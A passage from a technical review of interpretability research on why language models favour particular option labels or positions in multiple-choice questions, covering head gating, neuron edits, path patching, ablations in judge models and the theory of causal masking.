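The first term rewards gates that make the right text $y$ more probable after the prompt $x$. In the second, $\sigma^{-1}$ is the inverse of the sigmoid function, clipped to keep it finite, and increases with the gate. The researchers first fit the gates with $\lambda = 0$. From that starting point they fit them twice more, once with a positive $\lambda$, which pushes gates towards 1, and once with a negative $\lambda$, which pushes them towards 0. Comparing the two fits shows each head's role:

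| Role of the head | Gate when pushed towards 1 | Gate when pushed towards 0 | Expected effect of removing the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | high | high | performance falls |
| Interfering | low | low | performance rises |
| Irrelevant | high | low | little change |

In four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, removing heads had the predicted effects. However, a head's role often changed when Nam and colleagues repeated the fitting from a different random start. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, 55.7 per cent of the heads in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct were interfering in at least one of ten fits, but none were interfering in all ten. Similarly, 68.2 per cent were facilitating in at least one fit, but only 3.0 per cent in all ten. Nam and colleagues conclude that a head can help or interfere depending on which other heads are active. A head that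 causes a bias in the intact model may therefore stop causing it after another repair changes other heads.

Causal head gating does not show what an interfering head computes. Using it to study selection bias would also require test questions whose right answers are spread evenly over the letters. If "A" were never right, weakening any head that favoured "A" would improve the score, even if that head responded sensibly to the options.

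A contrastive version of the method tunes the gates to preserve performance on one set of prompts and destroy it on another. Nam and colleagues used it to make a model ignore written instructions but still learn from examples. They tested the gates on turning singular words into plurals, a task left out of the fitting. Accuracy fell from 98 per cent to zero with instructions, but only to 92 per cent with examples. Gates meant to block learning from examples reduced accuracy with examples to zero, but also reduced accuracy with instructions from 98 to 21 per cent. The same method could be used to remove the preference for "A" on meaningless questions while preserving right answers on real ones, but it might also reduce accuracy on the real ones.

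### How often GPT-2 answers "A"

Li and Gao tested GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters on five datasets. Three already existed: three-object logic puzzles, ARC-Challenge (school science) and CommonsenseQA. They made the other two from tasks that GPT-2 does well when they are written as plain text. In the names task, the model has to complete a sentence such as "Lisa and Rachel went to the garden, and Lisa gave a bone to" with "Rachel". In the years task, it has to choose an end year for a war that is later than the start year.

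Every prompt listed the options in order from "A:" and ended with "Answer:". Li and Gao kept only questions whose right answer was not A, so every "A" in the table is an error. The last column gives the score for guessing at random among the letters other than A.

| Task (number of options) | Small | Medium | Large | XL | Guessing without "A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names (2) | 45.5% | 97.4% | 100.0% | 85.8% | 100% |
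| Logic puzzles (3) | 63.0% | 94.0% | 100.0% | 17.0% | 50% |
| Years (4) | 32.1% | 95.0% | 99.5% | 98.0% | 33% |
| ARC-Challenge (4) | 54.6% | 91.6% | 97.6% | 69.9% | 33% |
| CommonsenseQA (5) | 34.8% | 81.5% | 99.6% | 97.7% | 25% |

Large has the strongest preference for "A" and Small mostly the weakest, so the bias does not shrink steadily with size. Even when Li and Gao filled the questions and options with random words, the four models answered "A" 65, 82, 95 and 100 per cent of the time, in order of size. This suggests a fairly constant push towards "A", which patching between matched prompts would miss.

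Li and Gao call the effect a positional bias, but the first option was always lettered A.

### Late layers and neuron 1853

Li and Gao screened the MLPs by measuring how much more each one added to the logit of "A" than to the logit of the correct letter. The MLPs that favoured "A" most were in late layers (numbered from 0): layer 9 of 12 in GPT-2 Small, 20 of 24 in Medium, 34 of 36 in Large, and 37, 38 and 44 of 48 in XL.

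In the last one or two layers, the MLPs favoured the right letter. They may have identified the answer too late to overcome the bias, or they may have lowered "A" on every prompt. Both would produce the same result in these tests, because "A" was never right. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* notes that some late MLP neurons oppose an earlier head's output, which could lower "A" regardless of the answer.

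Li and Gao ranked the neurons in the most biased layers by $|k|\,\lVert v \rVert$, where $k$ is the neuron's activation and $v$ its value vector. From the top ten, they selected those whose score for "A" exceeded their score for the right letter by more than 4. Neuron 1853 in layer 9 of Small, neuron 1541 in layer 34 of Large, and neuron 4191 in layer 38 of XL met both conditions on every prompt.

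They screened attention heads in a similar way. In Small, head 1 in layer 8 (L8H1) and head 8 in layer 10 (L10H8) stood out. On a sample prompt from the names task, the final colon attended more to "A" than to "B" in both heads. This attention pattern does not establish that the heads cause the bias, for the reasons given in the discussion of long lists.

Li and Gao also drew a "full circuit" of the bias in Small, made up of every component whose score difference exceeded 4. It includes 44 of the model's 144 heads. Without ablations, we cannot tell which of the 44 the bias depends on. This method is also more likely to select late components, because it measures only direct effects on the output.

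### A letter or an article?

The tokens that a value vector promotes suggest another explanation for the bias. For neuron 1853, the top ten are "The", "This", "A", "There", "It", "In", "We", "If", "When" and "An". These words often begin English sentences, and "A" is one of them because it is an article. The neuron may simply help the model begin a sentence after "Answer:".

The model's output fits this reading. On one logic puzzle, GPT-2 Small gave "A" a probability of 17.1 per cent, followed by "The" at 8.8 per cent, "On" at 3.5 per cent and "I" at 3.0 per cent. The correct answer, "B", ranked 20th at 0.9 per cent. If the model had been predicting an option letter, "B" and "C" should have ranked above "The" and "On".

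In GPT-2 Medium, neuron 3713 in layer 20 promotes "a", "an", "another" and "something", which again suggests a link to the article "a". Neuron 1731 in the same layer promotes "first", "First", "1" and "begin", so it may have more to do with being first in a list, though it met the selection conditions only 38 per cent of the time. In GPT-2 XL, the top tokens of neuron 4967 in layer 44 include "A", "a", "AIN" and "aic", which all contain the same letter but have no common meaning. GPT-2's preference for "A" could therefore come from a mix of its associations with the article, the letter and the first position.

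Li and Gao did not test these explanations separately, but simple changes to the prompt could. Ending the prompt with an open bracket, as in the tea-and-coffee example, would make an article unlikely to come next. Labelling the options Q, Z, R and X would remove the letter A, and listing the labels in reverse would move A out of first place. If neuron 1853 caused the bias by promoting "A" as the first word of a sentence, its effect should mostly disappear after the bracket.

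### An edit that adds the right answer

To repair the bias, Li and Gao changed the value vector of one neuron at a time:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v - \lambda_1 W_U[A] + \lambda_2 W_U[y]$$

Here $y$ is the right letter, $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 8$. The edit subtracts some of the output vector for "A" and adds eight times as much of the output vector for the right letter. The test used only questions that a model had answered with "A", so accuracy started at zero. After the edit to neuron 1853, GPT-2 Small answered every question correctly in all five datasets. Edits to the main neurons in Large and XL raised accuracy to between 91 and 100 per cent.

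The formula shows where this improvement comes from. Leaving aside the final rescaling, an active neuron with activation $k$ now raises the right letter relative to "A" by an extra

$$k\,(W_U[y] - W_U[A]) \cdot (8\,W_U[y] - W_U[A])$$

If the letters' output vectors have equal lengths, eight ninths of this push comes from adding the right letter and one ninth from removing "A". On a question with four options, only adding the right letter can systematically raise it above the wrong letters other than "A".

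The target letter probably changed from question to question, although the paper does not state this outright and describes the held-out results as achieved "without accessing gold labels". The paper defines the added vector as that of the correct choice, and the results would be hard to explain otherwise. If the edit always added "C", the model would be right on about a third of the ARC questions. If it added all the other letters equally, GPT-2 Small would have had to answer every ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA question correctly without help from the edit. With one or two worked examples in the prompt and no edit, the four models averaged only 23 to 47 per cent across the datasets.

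Each published example of an edited vector seems to contain a single target letter. The one for neuron 1853 promotes "B" and "b" most strongly, while those for Large and XL promote "C". The researchers therefore almost certainly gave the model the right letter for each question, including the held-out ones. On the names task, a fixed target would have been enough, because the answer was always B.

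Li and Gao also tried weaker edits, reducing $\lambda_2$ from 8 to 2. The table shows how many questions each edit corrected in GPT-2 Small, for neuron 1853 and neuron 788 in the same layer.

| Strength of the added letter, $\lambda_2$ | Neuron 1853, ARC | Neuron 1853, CommonsenseQA | Neuron 788, ARC | Neuron 788, CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 6 | 98.7% | 99.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
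| 5 | 93.0% | 96.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 4 | 63.9% | 64.9% | 97.8% | 99.7% |
| 3 | 16.8% | 14.3% | 70.6% | 92.9% |
| 2 | 1.3% | 1.0% | 15.5% | 26.9% |

The edit removes the same amount of "A" in every row. At a strength of 2, the edit to neuron 1853 corrects almost no answers, even though it also adds some of the right letter. Removing "A" alone would presumably correct even fewer. The effect is stronger in GPT-2 Large, where even the weakest edit to neuron 1541 corrected 37.5 per cent of the ARC questions.

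Neuron 788 worked better than neuron 1853, even though it met the conditions for a biased neuron on only half the prompts. Its top tokens are mostly words such as "and", "in" and "to", but they include "a". One possible explanation is that any strongly active neuron in a late layer can carry the added letter to the output, even if it did not contribute to the bias. Editing random neurons with similar activations would test this, but Li and Gao do not report such a control.

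The held-out results are also inconsistent. According to the paper, GPT-2 XL had three held-out logic puzzles, yet one edit scored 92.3 per cent on them. Three questions allow only scores of 0, 33.3, 66.7 and 100 per cent. The percentages fit a set of 13 questions, so the reported sizes cannot be right for this test.

A fairer test would set $\lambda_2$ to zero and include questions whose right answer is A. If neuron 1853 causes the bias, removing its contribution should lower the logit of "A" by a similar amount on every question, without changing the logit differences that depend on content. The present results show that changing one neuron can change GPT-2's answer, but not that the model already encoded the right answer and the bias hid it.

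### Swapping attention between two options

Li and Gao's second repair swaps the final token's attention weights on "A" and the right letter. If a head's weights are 0.7 on "A" and 0.1 on the right letter, the swap changes them to 0.1 and 0.7. The paper's formula swaps the two weighted outputs instead, which would leave their sum unchanged, but the text describes swapping the weights, so the researchers presumably did that.

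This repair also uses the right answer, to choose which label gets the extra attention, yet it rarely worked. The table shows the percentage of questions corrected in the larger part of each dataset, using the more effective of the two heads tested in Large and XL. The two heads in Small had identical results.

| Model and head | Names | Logic puzzles | Years | ARC | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
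| Small, L8H1 or L10H8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Medium, L18H12 | 92.5 | 21.8 | 3.4 | 24.3 | 1.7 |
| Medium, L20H5 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Large, L23H8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| XL, L34H14 | 0.0 | 12.9 | 0.6 | 3.3 | 0.5 |

Swapping attention in each of the two heads in Small corrected one answer out of 1,739, including the held-out questions. The swap had a large success only with L18H12 in Medium on the names task, where the right answer was always B and the swap always moved attention from the first label to the second.

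Li and Gao infer that MLPs matter more than attention heads for this bias. But the comparison isn't fair, because the neuron edit could boost the right letter by as much as they chose, while the swap could only redistribute a head's existing attention. The swaps may also have reduced the lead of "A" without overturning it, which would change the logit difference but not the accuracy. Later studies of larger models, covered in the next section, use path patching and head ablation to test the role of attention more directly.

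### Damage to other abilities

Li and Gao tested the edited models on 1,000 samples from each of three other tasks. One was summarising news articles, scored by overlap with a reference summary (higher is better). The other two were predicting text from Wikipedia articles (WikiText-2) and from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, both scored by perplexity (lower is better).

| Model | Summaries, before and after | WikiText-2 perplexity, before and after | Penn Treebank perplexity, before and after |
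|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 16.8 → 15.2 | 31.2 → 33.5 | 66.1 → 67.4 |
| Medium | 20.4 → 18.6 | 23.8 → 25.9 | 48.2 → 49.7 |
| Large | 21.5 → 19.9 | 20.5 → 22.3 | 41.8 → 43.2 |
| XL | 21.7 → 20.2 | 19.1 → 20.1 | 36.2 → 37.9 |

The edit worsened every result. Perplexity on WikiText-2 rose by 5 to 9 per cent, and summary scores fell by 7 to 10 per cent. Some damage would be expected if neurons such as 1853 help the model start sentences, because the edit makes them promote an answer letter in ordinary text too. On the original, plain-text versions of the tasks, the edited models still scored 79 to 91 per cent for names and 96 to 99 per cent for years. Li and Gao do not consider the damage serious, but they acknowledge that the method is not optimal and leave finding a less harmful one as an open problem.

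## Attention heads behind label sensitivity and order effects

In Li and Gao's GPT-2 prompts, the first option always carried the letter A, so a component that favoured the position looked the same as one that favoured the letter. Two 2025 studies of larger models avoid this problem by changing only the labels or only the positions, and both looked for the attention heads responsible. Yang, Jian and Li (2025), in *Option Symbol Matters*, kept the options in order and changed their labels. Dimino, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Positional Bias in Financial Decision-Making*, changed the order of options that had no labels. Several 2026 studies removed or patched heads in models that judge answers or pick options under pressure.

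### Same options, different labels

Yang and colleagues labelled the same options A to D, i to iv, 1 to 4 or x1 to x4. They tested five models on MMLU and on RACE, a reading test with middle-school and high-school parts. On the middle-school part, Mistral-7B scored 80.4 per cent with A to D and 54.5 per cent with i to iv. Llama-3-8B's scores varied by 1.6 points on MMLU but by 12.8 on middle-school RACE.

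These figures compare whole sets of labels, so they measure *label sensitivity*, which differs from label bias. A model that picks the first label whenever it is unsure, whether "A" or "1", would score about the same with both sets, so this test would not reveal its preference. Another model might favour no label but do badly with Roman numerals because it often fails to link them to the right options. Yang and colleagues do not report how often each model chose each label, so their results do not show which labels, if any, the models preferred.

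### Finding the heads by path patching

To find the heads involved, the researchers used pairs of prompts that differed only in their labels. They ran the first prompt and saved the output of every head, then did the same with the second. Next they reran the first prompt with one head's output taken from the second, and held the other activations at their original values. For each head, they computed

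$$e = \frac{\text{logit}_{\text{patched}} - \text{logit}_{\text{first}}}{\text{logit}_{\text{first}} - \text{logit}_{\text{second}}}$$

and averaged it over many pairs. A score of 0 means that the head made no difference, and −1 means that it accounts for the whole change between the two prompts. If the logit is 12 with the first labels, 7 with the second and 11.7 after the patch, the score is −0.3/5, or −0.06. Yang and colleagues call a head a key head if its score goes beyond −0.04. The average can be unstable, because pairs with nearly equal logits have a denominator close to zero.

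In Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads, only a few heads passed this threshold, nearly all of them in layers 15 to 25. The two strongest were head 31 in layer 18 and head 29 in layer 24. At the final token, both attended almost entirely to the four labels, and the layer-18 head attended most to the label the model then output. Two heads with weak effects spread their attention over the question and the option texts. Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B also had a few key heads in their middle and later layers.

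Yang and colleagues conclude that these heads make the model depend too much on the labels. However, the heads look much like the correct-letter heads in Chinchilla, which also attend to labels and which a model needs in order to answer. A head that attends to a label can still depend on the options' content, because earlier heads can use that content to determine which label it attends to.

The score has a similar weakness. When the labels change from A–D to i–iv, even an unbiased model must change its output from "A" to "i", so some heads have to carry that change. Path patching between such prompts will find those heads whether or not they favour any label.

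Evidence from models that process images suggests that strong attention to labels can be useful. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* measured the gap between the largest and second-largest attention weights that certain heads gave to the labels. Accuracy tended to be higher for label sets with a wider gap, and the same heads showed this pattern on a second dataset. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that some label sets may lower accuracy because these heads don't attend to one label much more than the others.

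### Removing 32 heads

Removing the heads is a stronger test. Yang and colleagues took the 32 heads with the largest effects in Llama-2-7B, about 3 per cent of the total, and replaced their outputs with zero or with their average over 1,000 questions. They compared both ablations with their own correction, CEDE. The table shows accuracy on MMLU in per cent, and the range between the best and worst label sets in percentage points.

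| Change to the 32 heads | A–D | i–iv | 1–4 | x1–x4 | Range, all four sets | Range without i–iv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5 | 25.5 | 37.6 | 39.1 | 13.6 | 2.5 |
| Set to zero | 34.5 | 32.5 | 38.8 | 36.0 | 6.3 | 4.3 |
| Set to average | 33.5 | 27.9 | 37.2 | 37.6 | 9.7 | 4.0 |
| CEDE | 38.1 | 35.9 | 38.1 | 39.5 | 3.7 | 1.4 |

Setting the heads to zero cut the range of accuracy across label sets by more than half, but nearly all of the improvement came from the Roman numerals. The unmodified model scored 25.5 per cent with those labels, about the same as random guessing. A score that low has little room to fall, so any disturbance that changes it will probably raise it and narrow the range. Among the other three label sets, setting the heads to zero widened the range and lowered average accuracy from 37.7 to 36.4 per cent.

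The rise from 25.5 to 32.5 per cent still needs an explanation, because damaging a model should not by itself improve its accuracy. The heads may have biased the model towards one numeral regardless of the question. A model that always answered "i" would score about 25 per cent on a balanced test. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model may treat "i" as the pronoun "I", much as GPT-2 may treat "A" as an article. Counting how often the model chose each numeral before and after the ablation would test for this bias.

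Both ablations make the 32 heads add the same vector whatever the labels are, so any remaining range must come from other parts of the model. The remaining range was 6.3 points in one case (46 per cent of the original) and 9.7 points in the other (72 per cent). These heads therefore account for only part of the label sensitivity, even when the Roman numerals are included.

The study also lacks a control with 32 randomly chosen heads from the same layers, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement with Roman numerals depends on these particular heads.

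### What CEDE changes

CEDE stands for "causal effect driven debiasing". It assumes that a head's output $v$ is the sum of a bias vector, which is the same for every question, and an answer vector, which depends on the question. Averaging over many questions should then cancel the answers and leave the bias, so the average $\bar v$ serves as an estimate of it. The method replaces each head's output with

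$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \alpha\,\hat e\,(v - \bar v)$$

where $\hat e$ is a weight based on the head's path-patching score and $\alpha$ sets the overall strength. If the assumption holds, then $\bar v = v_{\text{bias}}$, and the formula becomes

$$v_{\text{new}} = v_{\text{bias}} + (1 + \alpha\,\hat e)\,v_{\text{answer}}$$

CEDE therefore leaves the bias vector in place and makes the answer vector larger, so the bias matters less. The researchers used $\alpha = 20$, and their formula for the weights makes $\hat e$ average exactly 1 over the 32 heads, so the method as written multiplies the answer part by about 21 on average. CEDE amplifies heads that help select the answer, which helps explain why it can raise accuracy with the ordinary letters while removing the same heads lowers it.

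The averages also cover all four label sets, so anything a head adds only for Roman numerals will largely cancel out of $\bar v$ and remain in $v - \bar v$, the part that CEDE amplifies. CEDE can therefore correct a constant bias only by outweighing it, and it may strengthen a bias that depends on the label set.

CEDE nevertheless had the best MMLU results, with higher accuracy on all four label sets and the smallest range. With one worked example in the prompt, it raised accuracy with Roman numerals from 27.6 to 35.7 per cent and changed the other scores by about a point or less. On middle-school RACE, CEDE reduced the range across all four sets from 23.5 to 11.9 points, but setting the heads to zero reduced it further, to 10.9. Across the three sets other than Roman numerals, CEDE increased the range from 10.4 to 11.9 points.

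Adding the weights raised accuracy on MMLU from 36.9 to 38.1 per cent with the labels A to D, and from 33.3 to 35.9 per cent with i to iv. In a trial of different correction strengths on middle-school RACE with Roman numerals, $\alpha = 3$ already raised accuracy, but at $\alpha = 100$ the model mostly failed to output a valid label. Yang and colleagues tested the correction only on Llama-2-7B, which had the lowest MMLU scores of their five models, and they note that nobody could estimate averages for every possible set of labels.

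### Same companies, different order

Dimino and colleagues studied order effects without option labels. They asked instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters which of two companies was the better investment, and told them to answer with the company's ticker symbol, such as NVDA for Nvidia. The model doesn't have to link a letter to an option, because the answer itself appears in the list.

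The experiment used 18 large American technology and media companies, which form 306 ordered pairs. Each pair appeared with ten investment criteria, two wordings of the question and four descriptions of the model's role, and each combination ran three times, giving 73,440 observations. The two wordings differed in whether the companies were named before or after the criterion.

The researchers compared each company's probability when it was listed first with its probability when it was listed second. The table gives a robust average of the differences, in percentage points, for the first wording. Positive values mean that companies had a higher probability when listed first. The last column gives results for the largest model when the prompt described it as a conservative investment adviser.

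| Criterion | 1.5B | 7B | 14B | 14B, conservative adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamentals | 81.4 | 82.7 | 7.9 | 0.3 |
| Market sentiment | 82.7 | 35.2 | −2.1 | 0.0 |
| Growth | 74.6 | 36.5 | 0.0 | −48.8 |
| Innovation | 64.9 | 23.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Dividends | 68.1 | 59.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Risk | 62.1 | 31.9 | 28.1 | 0.0 |

The smallest model strongly favoured the first company on every criterion, while the largest was close to neutral on most of them. Dimino and colleagues highlight risk as a criterion where the bias persists at 14 billion parameters. But this effect disappeared when the model acted as a conservative adviser, and the same role produced a large preference for the second company on growth. With the second wording and no special role, the effect for risk was 6.3 points. The measured bias on risk therefore depends on the prompt as much as on the model.

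The study also reports an effect size, $r$, which shows how consistent the direction of the bias is but indicates little about its size. It equals the Wilcoxon test statistic divided by the square root of the number of pairs, and its maximum here is about 0.87, reached when every difference has the same sign. On technical indicators, $r$ was 0.87 for both smaller models, although the average effect was 82.7 points in one and 54.0 in the other. For the conservative adviser on risk, $r$ was 0.80 even though the average effect was 0.0.

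Part of the improvement with size could come from stronger preferences between companies, which would hide a position effect $p$ that had not changed.

### The heads that recur in Qwen2.5

To locate the bias, Dimino and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer and token position, then zeroed each attention head in turn. The logit lens showed little preference between the two tickers in early layers. A preference grew after about layer 20 in the smaller models, and between layers 35 and 40 in the largest. The logit lens also suggested that the 7B model slightly favoured the second company, but the table shows that model favouring the first on every criterion, so the logit lens results do not always match the model's choices.

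The researchers kept heads whose effects were above the 90th percentile and listed those that recurred across criteria and wordings. The largest model had 13 such heads, in layers 25 to 36 of 48. The two smaller models had five each, all in layers 16 to 23 except one in the first layer of the 7B model. Removing a head that early can disturb everything after it, so its high score may have little to do with position.

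Depending on the model, between 39.5 and 45.7 per cent of the high-scoring heads were the same under both wordings. If a tenth of all heads count as high-scoring under each wording, the overlap by chance would be about 10 per cent. The overlap is therefore far above chance, but a small change in wording still replaced more than half of the high-scoring heads.

### Position or a favourite company?

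The overlap means less if the score also picks up heads that favour particular companies. For each head $h$, the score is

$$A_h = (L[t_1] - L[t_2]) - (L_{-h}[t_1] - L_{-h}[t_2])$$

where $L[t_1]$ and $L[t_2]$ are the logits of the first token of each ticker, and $L_{-h}$ is the same quantity after the head's removal. The score shows how much the head favours one ticker over the other, for whatever reason. When Nvidia comes first, a head that always raises Nvidia's logit looks the same as one that raises the first company's. Averaging each head's signed scores over both orders would separate them, as it would for GPT-2's components.

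*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) split the scores that an evaluator gave to pairs of replies into a content part and an order part. The order part was on average 1.5 times as large as the content part, so a score from only one ordering of the replies mostly reflected which reply came first.

Dimino and colleagues had every pair in both orders, so they could have separated each head's response to position from its preference for a company. They describe combining scores across criteria and wordings, but not cancelling the company preference. If they ranked heads by the size of each score before averaging the two orders, they could have listed heads that respond to Nvidia as position heads. Some of the recurring heads may just copy tickers to the output, which would make them important in any prompt of this kind.

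The study used the ablations to attribute the bias to particular heads, not to test a fix. It does not report whether removing the recurring heads together makes the models choose the same company in both orders or changes which companies they prefer.

### Removing heads from models that judge

In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) removed attention heads from 41 open-weight models that judge between two answers. Removing the heads that ranked highest for position bias reduced the bias by 33 to 54 per cent, while removing random heads reduced it by about 3 per cent. Removing heads chosen on one benchmark reduced the bias by 51 per cent on others. This is much better evidence than an attention map or a ranking of heads, because it shows that particular heads contribute more to the bias than others, even when the content changes.

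About half of the bias remained, however, and other components seem to account for much of it. Mukherjee and Sitaram traced the effects that reach the verdict through intermediate components and found that more passed through MLPs (0.63) than through attention (0.39). The two figures come from separate calculations, so they need not add up to 1.

Their results also cast doubt on the method Li and Gao used on GPT-2, which screens components by their direct contributions to the output. Across the judges, these contributions had a correlation of only 0.31 with the effects of removing the components. Direct contributions peaked around layer 30, and causal effects around layer 18. About 82 per cent of the bias effect was indirect, so a direct score would miss most of it.

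Reducing a judge's position bias can make it less accurate. On a benchmark designed so that the worse answer has more surface appeal, 50 judges agreed with human labels 48.3 per cent of the time. Averaging over both answer orders to cancel position bias lowered agreement to 45.6 per cent, because position bias had partly hidden a preference for longer answers. Mukherjee and Sitaram do not describe varying answer labels independently of order, so their "position heads" may respond partly to the labels.

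A probe can also predict which verdicts will depend on the order. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, trained probes on the residual stream just before four small judges gave their verdicts. Swapping the answers changed 19 to 47 of 100 verdicts, while repeating the original order changed none. The probes scored 0.62 to 0.85 at predicting these changes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and still worked on a second benchmark without retraining. They did better than a combination of the judge's stated confidence, its logits, its choice and the lengths of the answers. The probes do not show which heads supply this information.

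### Heads that carry other influences

Experiments with misleading prompts suggest that a few heads can carry several influences on a model's choice. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) added hints that pointed to a wrong option, such as a user's guess, a false earlier answer or a wrongly labelled example. They then replaced the outputs of eight heads at the final token with the same heads' outputs from the prompt without the hint. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, this reversed 69 to 92 per cent of the answers that the hints had changed. Replacing the outputs of random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8 per cent. In two models, the researchers also selected the heads without using one type of hint, and replacing those heads' outputs still reversed 60 to 98 per cent of the answers that the omitted hint had changed.

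Some of these heads attend to the letter that the hint names. Gupta and colleagues caution that a head may attend to a letter because the model is about to choose it. This possibility also limits what we can infer from the attention patterns in Llama-2-7B. Gupta and colleagues did not vary the order of the options in their experiments.

*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar bottleneck when a persuasive passage led models to abandon a right answer. In Llama 3, head 24 in layer 17 had the largest effect. It copies whichever option it attends to, and persuasion changes where it attends. Like Chinchilla's correct-letter heads, it represents the four options as corners of a tetrahedron, but it attends to the options' texts rather than their labels. Gupta and colleagues report that their strongest heads in Llama and OLMo are the same ones Sun and colleagues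 identified. A preference for the first option could also reach the output through these heads if an earlier part of the model directed their attention to that option, but neither study tested this.

Weakening such a shared route also blocks useful information. When Gupta and colleagues reduced Gemma-2-2b's attention to a user's guess to a tenth of its usual strength, they removed 75 per cent of the extra wrong answers that the guess caused, but also 76 per cent of the accuracy gained when the guess was right.

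Removing heads carries a similar risk. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) studied a model that tends to choose an option by its name, even when the names have been swapped so that the description points to another option. No single head changed the rate of these choices by more than 8.8 percentage points. Removing the 80 heads with the largest effects lowered accuracy with the original names to 41.9 per cent, so those heads did more than read names. Blocking attention from option markers to names across four layers had a far larger effect on the preference than any set of heads tested.

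Removing just a few attention heads can sometimes damage an ability. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing five heads from Llama 3.1 8B cut its score on a set of arithmetic problems from 78.5 to 30.1 per cent, while scores on other tasks fell by only about a point. It also identifies heads in two smaller Llama models that especially affect knowledge-based multiple-choice tests. Removing such heads to correct a bias could leave a model fluent in general but worse at choosing answers.

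### Are there separate position heads and label heads?

None of these studies measured both biases in the same model while varying position and label independently. Comparing the heads found in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5 cannot show whether the same heads are behind both biases, because layer and head numbers in one model don't correspond to those in another. The tasks also differ, since a model that answers with a letter has to link the letter to an option, while a model that answers with a ticker can copy it from the list.

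The evidence favours the view that label and position biases act partly through the same attention heads. Heads that select or copy an answer can transmit the effects of hints and persuasion, as well as knowledge of the right option, and they could transmit both biases in the same way. The biases may still have separate sources. In Olmo, for example, patching suggested that one layer supplies the position of the answer and a later one supplies its label. Dimino and colleagues also found that the heads involved depend considerably on the wording, although Mukherjee and Sitaram found that some remain important across benchmarks. Calling a head a "position head" is therefore reasonable only for the model and type of prompt in which someone has tested it.

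Removing candidate heads under the four prompts of the worked example would show more clearly what each head does. A true position head would reduce only $p$, a true label head would reduce only the label effect $l$, and a shared answer-selecting head would reduce both, along with the content effect $c$. Suppose removing a shared head halves every effect, from $c = 0.4$, $p = 0.7$ and $l = 0.3$ to 0.2, 0.35 and 0.15. The measured position bias falls by 50 per cent, which is within the range that Mukherjee and Sitaram report, but the preference for X also falls by 50 per cent. The model's top-scoring answer stays the same in all four prompts, because halving the log-odds cannot change their sign. A control with random heads would not reveal that the head is shared, because most random heads have little effect on $c$, $p$ or $l$.

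## Causal masking and positional encoding as sources of order effects

Attention heads that select an answer can pass on a preference for the first option only if an earlier part of the model processes that option differently. The causal mask and the positional encoding could both cause this difference on every prompt, without any specialised head. The mask lets later options attend to earlier ones but not the reverse, and it gives early tokens more routes to the output. Positional encoding can weaken attention between distant tokens. Researchers developed most of the theory about these effects to explain why models miss information in the middle of long documents, so it needs some adjustment to apply to a short list of options.

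### How influence builds up on the first token

If each token in a three-token prompt divides its attention evenly among the tokens it can attend to, token 1 gives all its attention to itself, token 2 gives half to token 1 and half to itself, and token 3 gives a third to each of the three. If we leave out the MLPs and the residual stream for now, each layer replaces a token's vector with the weighted average of the vectors it attends to.

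After one layer, the vector at token 3 contains equal parts of the three original vectors. In the second layer, token 3 averages the same three positions again, but their contents have changed. Position 1 still holds only token 1, while position 2 is now half token 1 and position 3 is a third token 1. The share of token 1 in the new vector at token 3 is therefore

$$\tfrac13 \times 1 + \tfrac13 \times \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 \times \tfrac13 = \tfrac{11}{18}$$

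or 61.1 per cent. Further layers increase it:

| Layers | Share of token 1 | Share of token 2 | Share of token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 61.1% | 27.8% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 78.7% | 17.6% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

In this example, token 3 attends equally to all three positions in every layer. Token 1 still gains influence over token 3 because its information also arrives through the later tokens.

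Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that the same collapse happens when attention is uneven and depends on content. If $P^{(t)}_j$ is the share of token $j$ in a later token's vector at layer $t$, then for every token after the first

$$P^{(t)}_j \le C\,\bigl(1 - (j-1)\,\varepsilon\bigr)^t$$

where $C$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants between 0 and 1. The bound shrinks towards zero as layers are added, so the first token's share approaches 1. The proof assumes one attention head per layer, with no residual connections, MLPs or positional encoding. It also assumes that the weights that produce queries and keys stay below a fixed size, and that the combined effect of the value matrices does not grow without limit. Under these conditions softmax never reduces an attention weight to zero, so every layer passes at least a little of token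 1 along.

Limiting each token's attention to a window of recent tokens slows the collapse but doesn't stop it. If every token can instead attend to all of the first $K$ tokens, influence collapses onto that whole group. Wu and colleagues connect these results to *attention sinks*, tokens that attract very large attention weights regardless of their meaning. Earlier experiments had found sinks at the first token under a window mask, and at all of the first $K$ tokens when every token could attend to them, as the theorems would suggest. But the three-token example collapses without a sink in any layer, so a sink must involve something more, such as training.

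### What residual connections change

Real transformers do not collapse in this way, and Wu and colleagues left the discrepancy as an open problem. The missing piece is the residual stream, which preserves part of each token's existing vector. We can include it in the example by letting attention supply a share $\lambda$ of the new vector and the old vector supply the rest. After ten layers, the vector at token 3 is made up as follows:

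| Share supplied by attention in each layer, $\lambda$ | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
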